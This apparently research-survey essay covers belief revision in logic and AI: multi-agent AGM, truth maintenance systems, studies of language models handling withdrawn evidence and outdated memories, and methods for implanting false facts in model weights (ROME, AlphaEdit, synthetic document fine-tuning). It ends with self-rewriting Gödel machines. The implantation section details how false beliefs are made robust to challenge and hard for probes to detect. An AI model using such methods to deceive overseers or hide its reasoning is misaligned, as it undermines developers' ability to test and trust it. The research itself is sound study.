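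A machine that others have classed as faulty may later recover, and the others then need a way to treat it as correct again. In 2024 Hans van Ditmarsch, Krisztina Fruzsa, Kuznets and Ulrich Schmid published a logic for this purpose, with updates that change whether an agent counts as correct or faulty. Some updates are public, others are more private, and a further kind can also change facts, so the logic can describe a machine recovering its proper state. The muddy children have no such update, so no child can register that the others are thinking clearly again.

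Ada and Ben could have avoided the problem if Ada had mentioned that she counts from 1. Cignarale and Kuznets leave the communication of assumptions for later work, because a message about an agent's assumptions has complicated effects on the agent that hears it. They note that others could use such messages to guide an agent's recovery or to corrupt it.

### AGM with more than one agent

Some of the AGM postulates need restating once agents hold beliefs about beliefs. One of them, Success, requires the agent to believe whatever it has just learned. Suppose Ada doesn't yet know that she is muddy, and her father tells her, "You are muddy, but you don't believe it." This is true when he says it, but once she accepts that she is muddy, the second half becomes false, so she can't keep believing the whole sentence. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean. Because of them, Cignarale and Kuznets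 cannot guarantee that an agent will believe an announcement after replaying it.

Success does hold for announcements about plain facts, as long as at least one of the agent's new worlds remains after the replay. The replay deletes every world in which the announced fact is false, and deleting worlds doesn't change the facts in the others. For announcements about beliefs, a weaker version of success is more suitable. It requires only that the agent accept that the statement was true when the speaker made it.

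AGM also requires the agent to respond the same way to logically equivalent inputs. Cignarale and Kuznets's conditions don't, since an agent may guess one trial model today and another tomorrow after hearing the same thing. They also don't require the agent to keep as many of its old beliefs as possible. Ben could have given up his own definition of a natural number even though he only needed to change his view of Ada's. The designer's method is closer to AGM here, and Cignarale presents its restriction on side effects as a principle of minimal change similar to AGM's.

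With several agents, minimal change has to cover other agents' beliefs as well as the agent's own. Changing Ada's picture of Ben must leave Ben's actual beliefs as they were. Both methods meet this requirement, which a theory of one agent doesn't need to state. The muddy children show why a further requirement would be useful. Each repair correctly left the other children's beliefs unchanged, but it also left each child with a false picture of the other two, which no single-agent postulate would detect.

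## A withdrawn reason: what should survive when support is removed

An agent can lose a reason for a belief without learning anything that contradicts the belief. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests how language models handle this with a small selection task. Candidate A has a score of 7, B has 9 and C has 5. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. B has priority, so the answer is B. Then someone withdraws the statement that B has priority.

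The answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, withdrawing the same reason would have changed the answer to A. An agent that always drops a conclusion when its reason is withdrawn gets the first version wrong, and one that always keeps the conclusion gets the second wrong. To get both right, an agent has to check whether anything else supports choosing B.

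### Beliefs that are in or out

The computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a program called a truth maintenance system to do this kind of bookkeeping. It runs alongside another program that does the reasoning. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) gives an early account, and the best-known version followed in 1979. The system stores each belief with its justifications. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" if none is.

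A justification has two lists. It is valid when every belief on its in-list is in and every belief on its out-list is out. The out-list allows a program to draw a conclusion from the absence of a belief, which the word "otherwise" in a rule often requires. "Choose B" has two justifications:

- in-list: "B has priority"; out-list: empty.
- in-list: "B has the highest score"; out-list: "somebody has priority".

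At the start, only the priority justification for "choose B" is valid, because "somebody has priority" is in and blocks the justification based on scores. The withdrawal removes the only support for "B has priority", so both that belief and "somebody has priority" go out. The justification based on scores then becomes valid, and "choose B" stays in for a new reason.

| Belief | B scores highest: before | B scores highest: after | A scores highest: before | A scores highest: after |
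|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has priority | in | out | in | out |
| Somebody has priority | in | out | in | out |
| B has the highest score | in | in | out | out |
| A has the highest score | out | out | in | in |
| Choose B | in | in | in | out |
| Choose A | out | out | out | in |

After the withdrawal, "B has priority" is out, which means the program has no reason to believe it, not that it is false. "B does not have priority" would be a separate belief with its own justifications.

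The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* lists the steps the system follows when it gains a justification, and the steps for losing one are much the same. The system clears the labels of all beliefs that depend, directly or indirectly, on the changed one. It then looks for a valid, non-circular justification for each of them. Suppose the program had also recorded that B's name is on the contract because B is the choice, and that B is the choice because B's name is on the contract. If A has the highest score, these two beliefs could keep each other labeled "in" after the priority is withdrawn. The system prevents this by clearing both labels first and accepting only non-circular support.

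If the new labels produce a contradiction, the system traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and retracts one. This is dependency-directed backtracking, and it performs far better than undoing the program's choices one by one, starting with the most recent, until the contradiction goes away. In the black swan example, it would find the four premises about the bird and ignore an unrelated belief about Paris. It would not determine which of the four to drop, so the Duhem–Quine problem remains, but with fewer assumptions to consider.

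### Sets of assumptions

Johan de Kleer published a different design in 1986, the assumption-based truth maintenance system. For each belief, it records every minimal set of assumptions from which the belief follows. Doyle's system instead has one current set of labels, which it recalculates after each change.

Let P be "B has priority", N be "nobody has priority" and S be "the scores are 7, 9 and 5". The record for "choose B" is then

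{P}, {N, S}.

The system leaves out {P, S} because P alone is enough. It also records that P and N contradict each other, so it never uses a set that contains both. After the withdrawal, the agent switches from assuming P and S to assuming N and S. It can then look up, without recalculating any labels, whether "choose B" still follows. It can just as easily check what would follow if A had priority, which makes the design useful for comparing several suppositions at once.

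The agent has to adopt N separately, because withdrawing P does not assert N, and S alone does not imply anything about whom to choose. Doyle's out-list makes this step automatically, while de Kleer's basic design requires someone to state N as an assumption. The records can also become very long. With thirty assumptions, the record for a single belief could in the worst case contain about 155 million sets, none of which includes another.

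### Does an agent need to keep its reasons?

Both systems follow what philosophers call the foundations approach, which says an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. The rival coherence approach says the agent should keep as many beliefs as it can while they fit together, regardless of where they came from. AGM is usually considered a coherence theory.

AGM contraction, which gives up a belief without adopting its negation, handles one of the two cases in the selection task. If B has the highest score and the agent would rather give up the priority than the scores or the rule, it still chooses B. If A has the highest score, contraction leaves open both the original situation, in which B wins, and one without the priority, in which A wins, so the agent is unsure, although the expected answer is A. Revising its beliefs with "B does not have priority" would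 lead it to A, but the withdrawal did not provide that information.

Pollock and Gillies argue that belief sets leave out information the agent needs. Suppose an agent believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it. The object may well be red, so the news is consistent with the belief, and AGM's Vacuity postulate requires the agent to keep it. But the agent no longer has any good reason to believe it. Pollock and Gillies call such news an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the link between a reason and a conclusion without being evidence against the conclusion. They represent an agent by a graph of all its arguments, with each argument's strength and the arguments that defeat it. Pollock built a program, OSCAR, that reasons this way.

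In such a graph, a rejected conclusion can still affect what the agent should believe. If Jones says that Smith is a liar and Smith says the same of Jones, an agent that trusts them equally should believe neither accusation. If Smith then reports rain, the agent should not believe that either, because the accusation against Smith is still unresolved. Pollock and Gillies conclude that the agent must store the accusation without believing it.

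A defender of AGM can reply that an agent who trusts its eyes also believes the lighting is normal. Learning that the lights are red contradicts that belief, so Vacuity does not apply, and a suitable entrenchment ordering will make the agent give up "red" as well. In the other case, the agent has stopped believing Smith is truthful, so a report of rain gives it only the belief that Smith reported rain. These replies work, but the designer has to supply a belief about lighting and an ordering that ties it to the belief about colour, which is the same information that a justification records in a more convenient form.

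A better argument for the coherence approach, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that people rarely remember where their beliefs came from. If every belief needed a remembered reason, someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not how they learned it, would have to give up that belief. The argument has less force for artificial agents, because a program can store its reasons more easily than a person can remember them. Almeida and Casals make a related case for going back to the older systems, whose designers had to make them run quickly and update in small steps.

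### What language models do

A language model has no "in" and "out" labels. After the withdrawal, the original statement and the model's earlier answer are still in the conversation, and the model has to disregard the statement without discarding everything connected with it.

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, received a message withdrawing some of the evidence, and answered again. Besides the selection task, the study used problems adapted from three existing benchmarks. In a bAbI problem, Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden. She is still in the garden if the report about the kitchen is withdrawn, but withdrawing the report about the garden means the answer should be the kitchen. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems. For example, Anne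 is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet, so she is still quiet if "Anne is blue" is withdrawn.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Direct" means the model gave only an answer, and "reasoned" means it first wrote a brief explanation.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: reasoned | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: reasoned |
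|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The 93.1 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a model that responds to every withdrawal by rejecting B and choosing the best of the other answers will always be right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters each, came close to this pattern. They got between 0.2 and 5.4 per cent right when the answer should stay, and between 87 and 99 per cent when it should change. In the two logic tasks, the correct answer after a change is always "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" after every withdrawal would also do well on the cases where the answer should change.

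The written explanations show the same mistake. In one problem, a candidate called S lost its priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two of Google's Gemma models stated the fallback rule correctly, then chose X as the highest scorer, with 774. They had treated S itself as withdrawn, when only its priority was. In a ProofWriter problem, two of Alibaba's Qwen models explained that nothing now supported a statement, then answered "False" instead of "Unknown", treating a statement without support as a false one.

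### Explanations, reminders and training

Writing an explanation first helped some models far more than others. On the selection task, in cases where the answer should stay the same, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 17.1 to 97.5 per cent, while Mistral's rose only from 5.4 to 9.0 per cent.

Five of the models also received reminders with the withdrawal. One kind told them to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the earlier answer if it still had support. When the answer should stay, this reminder raised direct accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the four tasks, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be careful. The reminder about the evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the selection task but lowered it by 0.8 points on FOLIO, so the lack of an instruction to reconsider does not fully explain the models' difficulty.

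Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, worked much better. After training on a thousand examples of the selection task, the same five models' average accuracy rose from 54.9 to 99.4 per cent on cases where the answer should stay. Training on the other tasks also produced large gains on those tasks. But the models trained on the selection task gained only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama 3.1 lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. A general procedure for checking what support remains should have carried over better, so the models may have learned only that in this task a candidate who loses priority is still a candidate.

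Model size affected accuracy, but larger models did not always do better. On the selection task, when the answer should stay, direct accuracy was 29.2 per cent for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 17.1 per cent for the one with 14 billion and 97.8 per cent for the one with 32 billion. Llama, with 8 billion, reached 91.1 per cent. The harder tasks remained difficult for the largest model. Its accuracy on FOLIO questions fell from 82.2 per cent at first to 40.8 per cent after a withdrawal that should have changed nothing, or to 62.6 per cent with an explanation. All ten models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so these scores are poor evidence of how the leading models would do.

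### Keeping an answer too long

Other experiments have found the opposite error, in which a model keeps an answer it should change. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) made small edits to the premises of logic problems and asked the same question before and after. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 67 per cent of the problems correctly before the edit and 47 per cent after it. When its first answer was right but the edit should have changed it, the model kept that answer 60 per cent of the time. It was always correct when an edit added support for the statement in question, and always wrong when an edit removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did better, answering 95 per cent correctly before the edit and 85 per cent after.

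Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 problems, so one answer moves a score by several points. In *DeltaLogic*, removing support always makes the answer uncertain, so no problem has a second reason that still supports the answer, as B's score does.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that Dhanda also used. On the selection task, it dropped answers too readily, scoring 29.2 per cent when the answer should stay and 100 per cent when it should change. On ProofWriter, it too often kept answers that should change, scoring 49.0 per cent when the answer should stay and 15.4 per cent when it should change. Because the model makes both errors, a general instruction to change its answers more often or less often could not correct both.

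Results for stronger models are more mixed. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) reports an experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues in which people and three frontier models read about an everyday rule, a case it should cover, and a counterexample. The models gave up the rule about as often as people did, but they almost never revised related beliefs to match.

### Memories that have gone out of date

An assistant that remembers its users for months has to make such extensions all the time. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer this. This is an update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, because the old memory was true when the assistant stored it.

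Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and buried the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones. They then asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that took it for granted (such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan), and asked for practical help without mentioning either fact. The table shows the percentage of good responses from two plain models and from CUPMEM, a memory system they built around the weaker model.

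| System | Does the old fact hold? | Question that assumes it | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best plain model. When asked, it usually recognised that a fact was out of date, but it went along with the same fact when a question assumed it. It also did worse when new information affected the old memory only indirectly, as the broken leg does, than when both concerned the same thing, such as the user's home city. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 15.7 per cent overall. These scores are for models from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

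CUPMEM works somewhat like Doyle's system. When a new conversation arrives, it searches for old memories that the new information might affect, including ones on other subjects, and marks each as active, out of date, replaced or unresolved. The model can then rely only on active memories. Other memory systems may also change old entries when they store new ones, but not necessarily because the new information has made them out of date. LightMem, which Chao and colleagues tested, often found the old memory when it stored the new one, but flagged only 3.3 per cent of those old memories for changes. CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini on practical requests, where a good answer requires more than knowing that the user no longer cycles.

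CUPMEM relies on a language model to guess which memories depend on which because, unlike in Doyle's system, nobody recorded the reasons when the memories were formed. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking these dependencies explicitly and keeping outdated memories as a historical record. The assistant should stop recommending cycle routes but still be able to say how the user got to work last spring.

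### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, mathematicians lost a widely used premise, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps, and according to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above 0. OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows roughly as *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, and both companies supplied proofs that a computer can check.

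Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One concerns cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. If the hypothesis is true, the time needed to find a clique of *k* points among *n* must grow roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. That theorem is still correct, but researchers can no longer use it to conclude that finding cliques is this hard. The refutation doesn't show that finding them is easier either, so in Doyle's terms both the conclusion and its negation are out.

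Other consequences did turn out to be false. The strong version of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so it is false too. Fortnow also lists the claim that finding the largest clique in a network of *n* points takes exponential time in *n*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had shown years earlier that a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for this problem, so that claim is also refuted. Anyone repairing this part of the theory has to check each result separately, because some results that relied on the false premise may still be true.

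The hypothesis also implied that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. The new algorithm is far too slow to refute that conjecture. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a later post on the same blog, gives two reasons for believing it, from a list the writer drafted two years earlier. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. The same could have been said of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation undercuts this reason without being direct evidence against P ≠ NP. The other, which the writer considers more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for problems like 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which the writer finds hard to believe. The refutation doesn't affect this reason, so P ≠ NP is retained, much as B is after losing priority.

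## A false fact in a language model: changing beliefs stored in the weights

In the selection task, the withdrawn statement was a sentence in the conversation. Most of a language model's assumptions are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, where a developer can't simply find a sentence and delete it. Retraining the whole model to correct one wrong or outdated fact would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact without altering the rest.

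Suppose a developer wants to change a model's belief about the location of the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The model should then give visitors to the tower different advice about which airport to use, which currency to bring and which language to practise. Its answers about the tower's height and the locations of Seattle's other landmarks should stay the same. Researchers usually test their methods on false facts like this one because a model is unlikely to have learned the new answer in its original training.

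### Finding the fact and overwriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves such facts. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

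1. In the clean run, they recorded the activations, the numbers that the layers compute along the way.
2. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation, then measured how much of the lost probability came back.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward modules contributed much more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

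Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix W in such a module as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a key vector k gives a value vector.

1. To find the key for the Space Needle, the method averages the module's activations over short random texts that end with the name.
2. To find the new value, it searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the module outputs it. The search also keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the old ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
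3. It changes W so that the key now gives the new value.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified formula for the third step. If k₁ is the key and v₁ the new value,

W_new = W + (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁).

Multiplying W_new by k₁ gives exactly v₁. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v₁ − W k₁) times (k₁ᵀ k) / (k₁ᵀ k₁). That fraction is 0 if the two keys are at right angles, but if it is 0.3, the other subject's output shifts by 30 per cent of the change meant for the Space Needle. ROME's full formula uses statistics from Wikipedia text to keep this interference small, but it still builds up over many edits.

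AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, removes from each change any part that would affect a chosen sample of facts. In theory, the model's behaviour on those facts stays exactly the same, but this guarantee covers only what the sample represents. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments, making 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model preferred the new answer in 99 per cent of cases, and in 93 per cent when the prompt was reworded. But its score on questions about closely related subjects, which should not have changed, fell from 89 to 69. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also damaged general abilities and made the model worse at refusing unsafe requests.

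### What should follow from the edit?

The right answer to a reworded prompt is obvious, but what else an edit should change often isn't. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in a list of twelve open problems. An edit usually consists of a prompt and an answer, with no source or explanation. If the Space Needle is in Paris, perhaps somebody moved it there, or perhaps Paris built it. Seattle built the tower for the 1962 World's Fair, so if Paris built it instead, the model may also have to move the fair to Paris. Kennedy's assassination raised the same problem of judging which possible world is nearest, and the edit contains nothing that helps resolve it.

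The consequences of stranger edits are even harder to work out. Hase and colleagues ask what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese that NASA passed off as rock. A developer would want to test an editing method on such cases, but nobody can specify the correct answers. Even for ordinary facts, the right response depends on what else the model believes, since two agents with different priors can rationally draw different conclusions from the same news. It is also unclear when a model should resist changing its beliefs. Developers want it to accept their own corrections but not every falsehood a user types, and the usual tests don't distinguish the two.

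Hase and colleagues therefore built a small artificial world in which every edit has an exact answer. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and things from the database Wikidata, with dependencies that they chose themselves. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this corpus until it had memorised more than 90 per cent of 100,000 facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that a person attended a school as

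(1 + sentences naming that school) / (number of schools + all sentences about where the person studied).

Suppose there are four schools, and sixteen sentences place Grace at school A and none place her elsewhere. School A has a probability of 17/20, or 0.85, and school B has 1/20. In one setting, the researchers gave an edit the same weight as 1,000 extra sentences. At that weight, an edit moving Grace to B raises B's probability to 1,001/1,020, or about 0.98. If 70 per cent of B's graduates are politicians, compared with 5 per cent at the other schools, the probability that Grace is a politician rises from 0.08 to 0.69. No school's probability reaches 0 or 1, so a later edit can always reverse this one.

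The researchers then edited the language model by briefly fine-tuning a small set of its weights. The table shows how often the edited model's answer matched the Bayesian one when the edit should also have changed a second fact about the same subject.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact (where Grace studied) | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact (Grace's occupation) | 97% | 1% |
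| The same kind of fact as the edited one, about someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The same kind of fact as the dependent one, about someone else | 98% | 98% |

The edit changed the target fact and did almost no damage to other subjects, but the model did not update the facts that followed from it. The model was also inconsistent about the edited fact itself. After an edit, it could give a high probability to "Grace attended school B" but not to "'Grace attended school B' is true". It had handled such sentences badly before the edit too, so editing was not the only cause.

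Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method on a very small model, and noted that larger models might do better. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, had already found similar failures in ordinary pretrained models, and newer editing methods have not removed them. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.15 out of 1 on Cohen and colleagues' benchmark when edited with ROME, and 0.17 with AlphaEdit. It scored 0.44 with retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the relevant fact in the prompt.

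### Training on documents that presuppose the fact

The other main approach imitates the way the model learned its facts in the first place. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on thousands of invented documents from a world in which the new fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this recipe, based on one that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year:

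1. Write a description of the world, several paragraphs long, with background and consequences. For the Space Needle, it would explain how the tower came to be in Paris.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then write the documents and revise them once.
3. Put the same tag at the start of each document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
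4. Train the model to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, but not the tag itself.

In the first step, the developer chooses which possible world the model should adopt. This addresses one of Hase and colleagues' objections. The documents average about 500 tokens, and generating a full set cost roughly $80.

Slocum and colleagues found that a model applied a new fact much more often to indirectly related problems when they kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but used more distinct prompts to generate them. Its answers to direct questions hardly changed, since repetition without the added variety was already enough to teach the model to state the fact.

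The source of a claim has little effect on whether the model comes to believe it through training. Replacing respected institutions in the documents with invented ones made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened only the most absurd beliefs, although the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. An AGM agent with a premise about the reliability of its sources would have rejected all of the documents.

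### How deep the change goes

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents, AlphaEdit and prompting as ways to implant false facts in a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. For prompting, they used the most persuasive of 20 prompts. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others concerned earlier events, or were plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The hardest contradicted basic knowledge, for instance that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The false fact that the Space Needle is in Paris would probably be among the harder ones.

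The researchers measured "belief depth" in three ways. One is generality, which is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on such tasks, but less well for the most implausible facts. AlphaEdit did badly. Its edits link one short subject to one short answer, so the researchers had to split each story into single sentences, which the method was not designed for.

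A belief is robust if it survives being challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Beliefs created by prompting often did not survive, whereas those created with synthetic documents mostly did, except for some of the most implausible. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters kept its implanted beliefs however long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, and rarely switched between accepting and rejecting them partway through.

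One test of internal representation used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. For most facts implanted by prompting or documents, the probes classified the false version as true and the real one as false. A stricter test used a smaller Llama model holding 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths, and trained probes to identify the implanted falsehoods. Each probe was tested on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the document-implanted ones about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a falsehood, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe may be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their far more frequent use of words of surprise than ordinary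 web pages.

### One model for any false fact

Training a model separately on each fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact a developer put in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document came after a tag containing that document's fact, and the model learned to predict only the document. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did this 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after 10,000.

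On questions about consequences, the results were close to those of a separate training run for each fact, but the model gave up the beliefs more easily when challenged. The results were weaker for recent events, the easiest facts to implant with documents, because the model had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to cite the prompt as its source.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. Its scores rose on several tests, but as they acknowledge, the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. So they also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms surfaced often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained models they surfaced no more often for false facts than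 for true ones. Because the reward did not depend on the lens, this is better evidence than the answers alone.

### Are these beliefs?

Hase and colleagues describe three ways to think of a language model. It may be an agent with its own view of the world. It may be a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text, in which case an edit with no context doesn't show whose belief has changed. Or it may be a database, in which case the people who maintain it are responsible for any contradictions. The researchers also doubt that a few steps of training on a new sentence would trigger anything like belief revision, because nothing in a model's earlier training required it to revise beliefs over time.

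It is unclear which measure of a language model's confidence to compare with a Bayesian's probability. A model can express 80 per cent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by always giving the answer and adding that it is 80 per cent sure. Editing the model to change one of these need not change the other. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* concludes that language models have only a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies", and that the main problem is finding good ways to measure them.

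One argument for using the word "belief" is that developers train chatbots to give truthful and consistent answers, which some philosophers, including Hofweber, consider enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Slocum and colleagues draw on Daniel Dennett's view that having a belief is largely a matter of behaving in ways the belief would explain. Their experiments also suggest a difference between believing and pretending. A model trained to pretend that a fact was true stopped acting on it when they removed the instruction to pretend, whereas a model trained on documents kept acting on the fact without any instruction.

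The hardest case for both sides is the model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text. A sceptic can say that the model had two habits, brought out by different prompts, rather than one belief. A defender can reply that people also use formulas they would question on reflection. Sutradhar and Roger avoid the dispute by defining "believes" as "behaves as if it believes". That definition is enough for predicting travel advice, but not for a safety test that depends on a capable model failing to notice a deception. Such a model could notice the deception and still behave as if it believed it, so evidence from inside the model matters there.

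### Minimal change against consequences

Both methods usually achieve what AGM calls Success: the model accepts the new fact. It is harder to change everything that depends on the fact and nothing else. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track related beliefs and unrelated control beliefs after training on synthetic documents. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but the control beliefs, which should not have changed, moved too. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its control beliefs more reliably but did not always update the related ones.

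Developers face the same trade-off when they choose a training recipe. Slocum and colleagues trained models on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for ALS. Without the tag and web pages, the models sometimes brought up the subject where it did not belong, such as in advice about careers in healthcare policy. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models could recall a fact when asked but did not use it while doing a task. Højmark and Scheurer therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, to make the fact come up more readily. They also had more success with documents that resembled the task. The training had side effects, including answers that trailed off into gibberish between 2 and 10 per cent of the time in one model.

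Training a model on a single false fact can also make it worse at telling real things from fictional ones in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a made-up river. Models trained on documents about one fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model that took its facts from the tag kept most of it. Its training had included true facts and ordinary questions to which the tagged fact was irrelevant, which may have taught it to limit the change to that fact.

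Direct editing has no equivalent of AGM's contraction, because ROME and AlphaEdit need a new answer to replace the old one. A developer who has learned only that the Space Needle is no longer in Seattle has no new answer to supply.

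## A program that rewrites itself: whether it can trust its new premises

A developer who edits a language model decides what it should believe afterwards and can test the result. Some programs can edit their own code, including the assumptions in it, without anyone's approval. Such a program has to tell good changes from bad ones using only its present assumptions.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it is expected to do. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

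### Proof before change

The machine begins with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. The machine also stores a list of axioms, which are statements its proofs may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, the environment as far as the designer knows it, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's initial software, and its utility function. The search works like this:

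1. The machine runs many small programs that each try to write a proof, and shares out time between them in rounds. In round *i*, a program with initial probability P gets up to 2^*i* × P steps. With a probability of 1/8, it gets one step in round 3 and 128 in round 10.
2. A program can extend a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what the machine's memory held at a certain time. It therefore cannot insert an invalid step.
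3. It can also propose code that would carry out a rewrite.
4. If a proof shows that running this code at a given time has a higher expected utility than leaving the software alone, the machine runs it.

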